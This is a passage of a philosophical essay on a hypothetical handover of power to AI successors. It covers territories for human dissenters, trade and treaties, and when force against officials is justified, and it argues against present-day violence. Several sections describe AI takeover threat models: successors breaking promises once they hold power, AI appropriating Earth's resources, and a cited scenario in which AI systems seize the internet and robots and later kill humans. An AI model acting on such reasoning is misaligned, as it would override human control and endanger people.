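The successors could move instead of the dissenters. Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about digital minds, suggests separate jurisdictions, for example with humans governing the Earth and digital minds governing the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could visit, work and trade on Earth under some restrictions, as foreigners do now, but they could not vote there, so they could not outvote humans by copying themselves. Caviola calls the idea speculative.

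Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise that would leave humans more. They would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI systems would use the rest for whatever they judge morally best. He thinks both sides could be content, because most people care mainly about what happens near Earth and distant resources would take a very long time to reach. He would also make an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. He opposes giving humans a long-run veto over AI decisions, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

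Under this compromise, successors who began life in data centres on Earth would have to leave the solar system. The nearest other star is more than four light years away, so the journey would take over forty years even at a tenth of the speed of light. Caviola's division would be less demanding, since the successors could settle around the Sun.

Under both proposals, humans and their successors are likely to come into conflict over what humans do in their own region. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that humans may make serious moral errors there in exchange for good values elsewhere, but he also fears that they will neglect digital minds. Caviola would let humans keep digital minds that are content to be servants, although he notes that some people may object to creating a mind for servitude. If humans tortured conscious machines, successors who cared about those machines would have as good a reason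 to intervene as any government that learns of slavery in a neighboring country. A treaty that banned such cruelty from the start would probably last longer than one that promised humans complete freedom. Many dissenters would gladly accept the ban, since they don't want digital minds around anyway.

### What a human community would need

Published estimates of the smallest population that could last come mostly from people planning long space voyages, and they differ by a factor of several hundred. The anthropologist John Moore proposed about 160 people in 2002. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended about 40,000 in 2014. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage to the nearest star system and arrived at 98 people. In 2020 Jean-Marc Salotti estimated 110 for a settlement on Mars, based on the hours of work that survival would take.

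| Estimate | People | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years, with strict rules about who has children with whom |
| Salotti | 110 | Enough working hours to stay alive on Mars; genetics left aside |
| Moore | 160 | About 200 years, with careful family planning |
| Smith | 40,000 | About 150 years, with a margin for disasters and high genetic diversity |

The low figures depend on controlling reproduction. Using a computer to decide who has children together would take away much of the procreative liberty that dissenters were trying to keep. Smith's larger number leaves people freer and allows for losses from an epidemic.

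In the standard model of inbreeding, a population with N effective breeders keeps this share of its genetic diversity after t generations:

(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ.

After forty generations, about 1,100 years, a population with 50 effective breeders would keep 67% of its original genetic diversity, one with 500 would keep 96%, and one with 5,000 would keep more than 99%. The number of effective breeders is usually well below the total population, but 600 million dissenters would still have more than enough to keep nearly all of their diversity.

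A community needs far more people to sustain modern life than to stay genetically healthy. Iceland's 400,000 people live well, but they import most of their medicines and all of their computer chips. A community of 40,000 would have to buy almost everything from the successors or live much more simply, whereas 600 million people could make nearly everything themselves.

Dissenters would not need much land. At India's population density, 600 million people would fit into about 1.4 million square kilometres, a little under 1% of the world's land, and India grows most of its own food. A larger territory would be more comfortable and leave room for population growth. The quality of the land matters too, since people given the same area in the Sahara would die without desalinated water.

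The community would also need its own courts, schools and rules about AI. Its hardest legal problem might concern its children. Nozick thought someone must make sure children know what other communities exist, but he recognised that parents might want to hide this from them. Dissenters who had moved to escape AI rule might be just as reluctant to tell their children how well people lived under it. The community would not fully control its own schools if outsiders insisted on telling the children, but the children's right to leave would be of little use if nobody told them.

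Dissenters would face a worse dilemma over protection. A community that bans powerful AI can't defend itself against anyone who has it, so it depends on the successors' goodwill. If it builds powerful AI for its own defence, it risks repeating the handover it tried to escape. Limited defensive systems might solve this if engineers can make them strong enough to deter an attack and still keep them under control, but nobody has shown how to do this against much more capable opponents.

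### What it would cost to spare the Earth

For successors who could use the whole Sun, leaving humans the Earth would be extremely cheap. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc of radius R, about 6,400 kilometres. Its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 1 / 2.2 billion.

Caviola argues that digital minds might keep humans around if doing so took a negligible share of their resources, such as less than 0.00001%. Earth receives a share of the Sun's output about 220 times smaller than that.

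In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, replied to arguments of this kind by comparing sunlight to money. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune of about 170 billion dollars is 77 dollars. Yudkowsky argued that Arnault won't give you 77 dollars just because it is so little to him, and that successors would likewise need a reason to leave a gap in their solar panels for Earth's sunlight.

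Yudkowsky is right that an AI would not have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. His argument applies most strongly to AI systems that care nothing for humans. Caviola considers AIs whose minds may resemble human ones and lists several motives they could have: gratitude to their ancestors, an interest in preserving a rare species, respect, and the habit of obeying the law. Since sparing humans would take so little, even a very weak motive of this kind might be enough, just as Arnault would surely pay 77 dollars to stop a stranger from dying in front of him.

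But successors who want as many happy minds as possible wouldn't care how small a share of all resources the dissenters used. They would care how many minds the Earth's sunlight could support, which is six million digital minds for each dissenter on the rough scale used earlier for the right to life. Caviola sees this danger even if successors share human values. He asks how people would treat a small, peaceful nation that spent trillions of dollars on each of its citizens while others went hungry. Some would want to take part of its wealth, and successors might feel the same way about humans.

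The price also depends on how far the successors have spread.

| Energy successors collect outside the Earth | Share of all available energy that sparing the Earth would cost |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| As much as reaches the Earth | 50% |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 0.05% |
| All of the Sun's output | 0.00000005% |

In the early years, successors could spare the 1% of Earth's land that dissenters need, but they could hardly give up the whole planet. A quarrel over land and electricity would be most likely then, and humans would still have the most bargaining power, so dissenters would do best to settle the boundaries during this period.

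### Keeping the peace through trade

Trade is another way, besides separation, to avoid such a quarrel. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein want humans and AI systems to do as much business with each other as possible. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

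| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They think political rights are probably unnecessary. Humans could then sell an AI system computing power in return for a new vaccine, and a court could enforce each small deal. If each deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 deals are worth more than the attack, so both sides do better by keeping the peace. A contract not to fight would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off would help only under some assumptions about the payoffs, because it benefits AI systems at humans' expense,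 giving humans a reason to withdraw it later.

The result depends on trade continuing. If each deal has a chance q of being the last, the expected total value of trade is 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only when q is below 0.06%. An AI system that expected humans to have nothing left to sell in a few years would have little reason to wait.

Salib and Goldstein reply that humans could go on trading even if AI became better at everything. If an AI system could write 1,000 pages of research or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person could write one page or cook five meals, the AI would give up ten pages for each meal it cooked, and the person only a fifth of a page. Both would gain if she cooked for the AI in exchange for five pages a meal. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can live on her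 wages. If the energy that keeps one cook alive could run a hundred cooking machines, nobody would pay her enough to buy that energy.

Peace through trade is therefore more convincing for the first decades than for the long run. It also fits poorly with separate territories, because the more completely dissenters cut themselves off, the less the successors would lose by attacking them.

### Who would enforce the bargain

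The successors' promise to leave the dissenters' territory alone is as hard to enforce as the contract not to fight that Salib and Goldstein describe, because once the successors hold power, no one else can punish them for breaking it. In a similar position, the United States broke many of the roughly 370 treaties it had made with Indigenous nations.

The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie set aside a large territory, including the Black Hills, for the Lakota and their allies. Nobody could take any of it without the signatures of three quarters of the adult men. Six years later, an army expedition reported gold in the hills. The Lakota refused to sell, and after a war Congress cut off their food rations until they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed, and in 1877 Congress took the land anyway. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than 100 million dollars in compensation.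 The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land.

The treaty contained a supermajority rule that protected the weaker side, but the stronger side ignored it as soon as the land became valuable. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1903 that Congress could break such treaties by passing a law. Still, an old promise can bind a powerful state if its own judges take it seriously. In 2020, in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, the Court held that the Creek reservation still existed for the purposes of criminal law because Congress had never abolished it.

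The Amish have done much better. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, and it fined three Amish fathers for taking theirs out after the eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court exempted them on grounds of religious freedom, and the exemption has held for more than fifty years. It has little effect on other Americans, since it concerns a year or two of schooling in communities that support themselves. The Amish are also citizens, and their neighbours want the same religious freedom for themselves. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have asked the children what they wanted, and AI successors could one day make the same objection about the dissenters' schools.

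Dissenters' prospects would be better if their territory held nothing the successors badly wanted, and if the successors relied among themselves on the same property rules that protected dissenters. The second condition is more promising. If humans lost ownership of the Earth because stronger minds could make better use of it, every digital mind would have to fear the same treatment from the next, more capable generation. Successors would therefore have a selfish reason to respect existing property rights, even those of weak owners, though this reason would be weaker for a mind that expected to stay the strongest.

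Humans could also keep physical control of something the successors need, such as their power plants. This would leave the handover incomplete, and it would work only until the successors built their own plants. Rival groups of successors could also guarantee the dissenters' territory, as the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. Germany still invaded Belgium in 1914, though Britain went to war in response.

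The remaining hope is to create successors who want to keep the promise. That protection would not depend on human strength, but engineers would need to know how to give AI systems lasting values, and to check that they had succeeded before anyone transferred power. The standard would have to be very high, because even a 0.1% annual risk of a breach would leave the promise with only about a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

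### What a territory cannot give back

Even a treaty that held forever would leave dissenters with no say over the wider world. If successors decided to move asteroids or build around the Sun, people on Earth could ask them to be careful but could not vote on it. Most people already live with a mild version of this. A Dane cannot vote in American elections, however much they affect her. But Denmark has allies, and the balance of power between countries changes over time, whereas the human territory would probably never match the successors' power.

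A territory of their own would not satisfy dissenters who object to humanity as a whole being replaced. It would also fail those who had to leave a particular place to live there. A family forced to leave the village where their ancestors are buried may feel as the Lakota do about the Black Hills, and an equally fertile valley elsewhere would not make up for the loss.

A good exit removes the need for unanimity if it leaves a dissenter with everything the others owe her. Supporters don't need her permission to stay childless or to let AI systems run their own towns. But they take something from her if they make her move, or if they give AI systems the power to decide whether her territory survives. Making her move might be defensible if she is generously compensated, like a farmer whose field is taken for a railway. Giving the successors power over her life is much harder to defend, because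 no payment could make up for a mistake and everyone on Earth would share the risk, however they voted. That decision has to be collective, so the dispute over how large a majority it requires remains.

Dissenters would also have to agree on the terms of their own exit. If 500 million of them accepted a treaty and 100 million rejected it as too risky, the 500 million could not waive the others' claims any more than the original majority could.

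## Whether dissenters may resist by force

Suppose a majority enacts compulsory replacement and offers dissenters neither a territory nor another vote. The courts have rejected every appeal, and officials have orders to proceed. A dissenter may be sure that the decision has no authority over her and still wonder whether she may use force against the officials who carry it out, because injuring an official requires much more justification than disobeying one.

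### Hobbes and Locke on rulers who kill

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave rulers more power than almost any other major philosopher did, yet he thought nobody could give up the right to fight back against a killer. He argued that people give up rights voluntarily and always for some good to themselves, and a man who let others kill him would get nothing in return. A man whose words seem to surrender the right to resist therefore cannot have understood them. In Part II, Hobbes extends this right even to a man who has been justly condemned.

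Hobbes gives the dissenter a *liberty* to resist, meaning that she has no duty to hold still, but no claim that the others leave her alive. He held that subjects authorise whatever their sovereign does, so a sovereign who kills an innocent man does him no injustice. He also wrote that anyone outvoted in the choice of a sovereign must accept the result "or else justly be destroyed by the rest". He forbade people to resist the sovereign in defence of somebody else, but allowed people who all face death to join together. All 600 million dissenters could therefore fight together, but a supporter could not help his dissenting sister resist. He could still fight for himself if he panicked when his own turn came, because his yes vote did not give up that liberty.

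Hobbes's theory does not support resisting a handover to AI. He thought people owe obedience to whoever protects them, for as long as the protection lasts, so an AI government that kept a dissenter safe could claim her obedience.

Locke argued in the last chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* that legislators put themselves into a state of war with the people if they try to destroy the people's lives, liberties or estates, or "put into the hands of any other" an absolute power over these things. The people then owe them no obedience and may set up a new legislature. Locke thought that delivering a people to a foreign power also dissolves the government, because they formed a society to live under their own laws. A parliament that permanently signed its powers over to AI systems would come close to fitting both descriptions. Locke added that people may act before the tyranny is complete,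 since it would be mockery to tell them to wait until they are in chains.

Locke held that the people should judge whether rulers have broken their trust. In the world vote, that answer favours the supporters, who are nine tenths of the people. He also wrote that every man judges for himself whether another has put himself into a state of war with him. This preserves the dissenter's right to resist, but it leaves her and the majority with no common judge. Critics feared that his doctrine would cause constant rebellions. Locke replied that people put up with a great deal and seldom rebel until the harm is widespread. He may have been right, but this does little to help a minority whose grievance hardly anyone else shares.

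### Whether officials have special protection

In 2017 two police officers in Ohio beat a driver, Richard Hubbard, who had stopped a few feet past a white line at a traffic light. Most people would agree that a witness may use force to stop two civilians from doing this. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that it makes no difference that the attackers were police. His *moral parity thesis* holds that people may defend themselves and others against officials on the same terms as against private wrongdoers. The opposing view, which he calls the *special immunity thesis*, sets much stricter terms for using force against officials.

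Brennan doubts that governments have any authority, but his argument does not depend on this. A government may have authority to collect taxes but none to commit grave injustices. In his example, someone shoots an officer returning an escaped slave under the Fugitive Slave Act, and Brennan finds it implausible that citizens had a duty to let the officer proceed. His paper *When May We Kill Government Agents?* applies the thesis even to reasonably just democracies, so a fair vote for replacement would not protect the officials who carried it out from such force.

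*When All Else Fails*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Brennan's book of the same name, suggests that his thesis may be close to a tautology. For any feature said to give officials immunity, Brennan can imagine a private person with the same feature and ask whether she would be immune too. If the review is right, the thesis leaves open whether carrying out a fair vote gives anyone immunity.

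Sepe, in *When All Else Fails*, another review of the book, argues that it can be. People who disagree about justice can often agree on what makes a procedure fair. A society that follows fair procedures will sometimes get things wrong, but Sepe expects it to be more just than one in which all citizens enforce their own opinions of what is just. Suppose an officer is using force on a man. A passer-by thinks this is unjust and attacks the officer, and a second passer-by mistakes the first for the criminal and attacks him. All of them may mean well, but without a shared rule about whom to trust, somebody could easily die by mistake.

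Sepe's argument is a good reason not to attack a tax collector. An innocent man whom a fair court sends to prison should usually appeal rather than fight his guards, because the court can still free him and compensate him. But if the guards are taking him to be hanged, nobody can correct the error afterwards, and few people would blame him for struggling. Sepe's argument also assumes that the law is not egregiously unjust. A law for killing dissenters would be, and on Christiano's account the vote behind it would have no authority.

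People may still resist when they shouldn't. Brennan, in *Is Belief In the Moral Parity Thesis Dangerous?*, replies that people may use force when the conditions for it really hold, not whenever they feel wronged. They need a reasonable belief that those conditions hold, and should give a police officer more benefit of the doubt than a stranger. He also thinks wrongful obedience is far more common than wrongful resistance. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks to someone who had stopped responding.

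Brennan may well be right about the average person, but rare exceptions add up in a large group. If one in a million of the 600 million dissenters wrongly concluded that she was entitled to attack somebody, there would be 600 attackers. So it matters a good deal how strict the conditions are.

### The conditions of defensive force

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about the details, but most accounts of self-defence draw on five conditions.

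- *Unjust threat:* someone threatens to violate a right that the victim has neither waived nor forfeited.
- *Imminence:* the attack is under way or about to begin.
- *Necessity:* no less harmful response would work about as well.
- *Proportionality:* the harm done is not excessive compared with the harm prevented.
- *Liability:* the person harmed has lost the usual right against it, typically because he is responsible for the threat.

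Imminence is the most disputed of these requirements in law. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping it because it forbids a victim to save herself when force is already the only way to stop an attack. For example, a kidnapper may plan to kill his captive next week, but her only chance to escape by force may be tonight. It would be cruel to make her wait, but she is already a prisoner and has overwhelming evidence of what he intends. Where the danger is further off or less certain, the requirement is a useful check on people who are too quick to believe they have no alternative.

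The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that philosophers disagree more about liability. In one of its cases, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell to ask for help with his car, she mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. On the *culpability account*, she is not liable to defensive harm, because nobody could blame her for the mistake. On the *responsibility account*, she is liable, because she knowingly chose to do something dangerous and the twin did not. An official would be in the homeowner's position if his records wrongly listed a dissenter as a volunteer for death. If the dissenter could stop him by explaining the error, she would have to do that rather than use force, because defensive force must be necessary.

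The enforcers might also be machines. Breaking a machine that has no experiences only damages property, which is much easier to justify than hurting a person. But a developer might build a conscious digital mind to kill and give it no ability to refuse. That mind would be more like a man the wind blows down a well onto someone at the bottom. The responsibility account forbids killing him in self-defence, but many people find that too strict.

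### From killing to childlessness

All five conditions can hold when officials come to kill a dissenter. She has not waived her right to life, they are about to violate it, and lethal force is proportionate to a lethal threat. According to the encyclopedia, most people think this remains true when a whole gang attacks one innocent person, although many are uneasy about letting her kill any number of attackers. She must still flee if she can safely, and she needs a far stronger justification for harming bystanders.

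Other people may also defend a dissenter, though Hobbes thought otherwise. Suppose a man is beating his five adult children, and four of them refuse a neighbour's help while one accepts it. Many people think the neighbour may defend the one who accepts. Similarly, even if 5.4 billion people were willing to die, that would be no reason to abandon someone who wasn't.

Resistance to much stronger successors might be hopeless, and a hopeless act can't be necessary for survival. Yet it seems absurd to tell a woman under attack that she must not struggle because she will lose. Some philosophers justify her struggle as a defence of her honour, and others as a fitting protest.

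Threshold deontology raises a harder objection, because it implies that the officials would be acting rightly in killing a dissenter if the successors' lives were valuable enough to justify it. The encyclopedia describes a similar dispute about an engineer who is about to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one workman. Some philosophers think the workman may kill the engineer to save himself, even if the five then die, while others think he may not. This dispute matters to the dissenter only if the number of possible lives could justify killing her at all.

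Compulsory sterilisation threatens a grave and usually permanent injury rather than death. Most people accept considerable force against someone who is about to maim or rape, and forced sterilisation is not much less serious when a skilled surgeon does it. Once officials have seized a dissenter, her case for using force is nearly as strong as it would be against a killer, though she will more often have alternatives, such as leaving the country or finding a doctor who refuses to take part. If the contraceptive is in the drinking water, nobody is physically restraining her, and she has no case for violence if she can drink other water, tell the public and go to court. A fine for having a baby would be unjust on most views, but hardly anyone thinks it would justify injuring someone.

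Locke's view and the usual conditions for using force conflict in the case of handover. Locke treated the loss of self-government as grounds for resistance, even before it was complete. But if the AI systems would govern kindly, a dissenter who used lethal force would be killing people to keep her share in government. Philosophers of war discuss a similar case, in which a foreign army takes over a country and hurts nobody who submits. Many people think the country would be allowed to fight back, which suggests that political independence can be worth defending by force.

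The comparison with an invasion helps dissenters if a company or a general hands power to AI without asking anyone. It helps much less after a fair vote, because invaders have no mandate, whereas nine tenths of the population supports the transfer. Dissenters who fought to prevent it would also be imposing their preferred government on nine times as many people. Before the transfer they could still campaign, sue, strike and negotiate for a territory, so force would rarely be necessary. If the AI rulers later began killing people, people would have a full right to defend themselves, but probably little hope of success. That danger is a strong reason to refuse the transfer or demand better safeguards, but it doesn't make the vote an armed attack.

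When people freely stop having children, a dissenter has nothing to defend against, because they violate none of her rights, however much she grieves over the end of humanity. She might appeal to a proposal by the philosophers Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich, reported in the encyclopedia, that a person can be liable to defensive harm for acting wrongly even if he wrongs nobody in particular. If letting humanity end were wrong, a childless couple might then be liable to some defensive harm. But stopping them would mean forcing someone through pregnancy and childbirth, which would be grossly disproportionate. Anyone who tried it would be the attacker, and the couple could defend themselves.

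### Whether people who voted yes are liable

Officials could kill dissenters under the vote only because it passed, so the people who voted for replacement may share the blame. Each of them can say that his ballot made no difference, because replacement received billions more votes than it needed.

The encyclopedia describes a case that counts against this excuse. A man wants to drown his victim in a bath and offers 20 dollars to anyone who will help. While he holds the victim down, 110 people each pour in a litre of water, although 100 litres would be enough. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if he cannot escape otherwise. Redundancy is also a poor excuse in the world vote because, if the rule had required nine tenths, each of the 5.4 billion votes would have been essential, and it would be odd if a voter's guilt depended on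 how many strangers agreed with him.

Still, a vote contributes to a killing much less directly than a physical attack does, because officials must decide whether to obey it. Some philosophers think it takes more to make someone liable for enabling a killing than for committing one. Others think that civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to become liable to lethal force. A man who votes to send death squads to his neighbours plays only a small part in the killings, though readers will think his vote is terrible and he probably does too.

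In practice, force against voters fails the condition of necessity. Before the vote, the proposal may still fail, and a dissenter can still argue against it. After the vote, the danger comes from the officials, and hurting a voter does nothing to stop them. Ballots are also secret, so a dissenter who attacked an adult at random would have a one-in-ten chance of attacking someone who had voted as she did. People who voted yes may owe something milder, such as higher taxes to shelter or compensate the people they endangered. A minister who gives the order to kill bears much more responsibility than any voter, but the same conditions apply to using force against him.

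### Civil disobedience and refusal

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who practise it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the penalty to show their general respect for law. Rawls thought it was justified mainly against clear and serious injustices, normally after legal appeals have failed.

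Rawls's account of civil disobedience requires people to accept the legal penalty. Opponents of a handover could do this by, for example, refusing to transfer public records to the new government and going to jail for it. The account is a poor fit for people facing death, because Rawls had a nearly just society in mind, and nobody can ask people to accept a penalty when that penalty is what they are resisting. Brennan distinguishes civil disobedience, which tries to change the rules, from defensive action, which tries to stop one particular injustice.

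Officials can do more than anyone else by refusing to take part. Brennan argues that a promise to follow orders cannot cancel other people's rights, so police should not enforce seriously unjust laws.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments or occupations, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Part of this gap may be due to differences in the opponents they faced, and Brennan cites historians who credit earlier armed self-defence with some of the success of the American civil rights movement. Strikes and boycotts work because rulers need people's labour and money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rulers who rely on AI may need neither. Dissenters would therefore do best to use these methods early.

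### When supporters may use force

Dissenters can become the aggressors. If supporters build a town run by AI systems and dissenters attack it because they hate the idea, the residents may defend themselves and the police may arrest the attackers. The same holds if dissenters try to destroy conscious digital minds that threaten nobody. Protesters who sit down in front of a construction site are breaking the law, perhaps for good reasons. Police may carry them away but may not shoot them.

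Dissenters who are merely in the way are a different case. Suppose supporters want the land under a dissenters' village and the villagers won't leave. The villagers obstruct the plan but threaten no one. Most people think someone fleeing danger may not kill an innocent person who blocks the path, and the supporters have less justification than that because they are not in danger.

Supporters also may not provoke dissenters into attacking so that they can claim self-defence. In the encyclopedia's example, a man insults his rival's mother so that the rival will swing at him and he can hit back. The philosopher Kimberly Ferzan argues that he has lost the right to defend himself against the punch he set out to provoke. Supporters who cut off a village's food and waited for someone to break through the fence would have a similarly weak claim to self-defence.

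### Forecasts of war and the present dispute

Some writers expect a dispute of this kind to end in war. In a film extract in IEET's *The Artilect War* (2014), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis describes a future war between people who want to build superhuman machines, which he calls artilects, and people who want to stop them. His 2005 book of the same name calls the two sides Cosmists and Terrans and predicts billions of deaths.

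In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (October 2026), Torres complains that people who want AI to run the world have not thought about how the transition would go. Torres writes that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want this. That overstates the case, but the Blue Rose poll also found a majority of Americans against AI rule, so refusers could easily outnumber supporters. Torres presents war as a hypothesis about what might happen and supports no response beyond debate and persuasion.

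Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a war of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, as one of several scenarios they hope people will avoid. In it, two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and fewer than half of all humans accept them as a government. The humans who accept AI rule win the war with the systems' help, and live pleasantly until the systems no longer need them and kill them too.

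Nobody can assign a reliable probability to these forecasts, but they show why imminence matters between groups as well as between individuals. If Terrans believe they must strike before the machines are too strong, Cosmists have a reason to strike first. Each side could then cite the other's preparations as proof that it was acting in self-defence. A rule that forbids force until an attack is beginning guards against either side striking out of fear.

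The present dispute over AI development falls far short of the conditions for force. Nobody has enacted replacement, and no official has orders to kill or sterilise anyone for its sake. People do have evidence of risk. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that estimate, for the next ten years, from a safety researcher at Anthropic. Even if an expected loss of 800 million lives, which is 10% of eight billion, made almost any violence proportionate, proportionality is only one condition. An estimated risk over ten years is not an imminent attack, and informed people disagree widely about its size. Many people who work on AI are trying to reduce it. Companies in several countries are building these systems, so hurting one person would not stop the work, and it would probably discredit the people arguing for caution.

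The argument from expected deaths would also justify violence by the other side. Someone who believed that AI would soon cure ageing could blame its opponents for the deaths that a delay would cause and claim a right to attack them. Neither side could accept the other using this argument to justify violence.

Opponents of replacement also have better means than force. In *Suicidal Compassion*, for example, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs, an accusation he published where anyone can answer it. People whose view is already popular, and who can still vote, sue, organise and publish, cannot claim that violence is their only defence.
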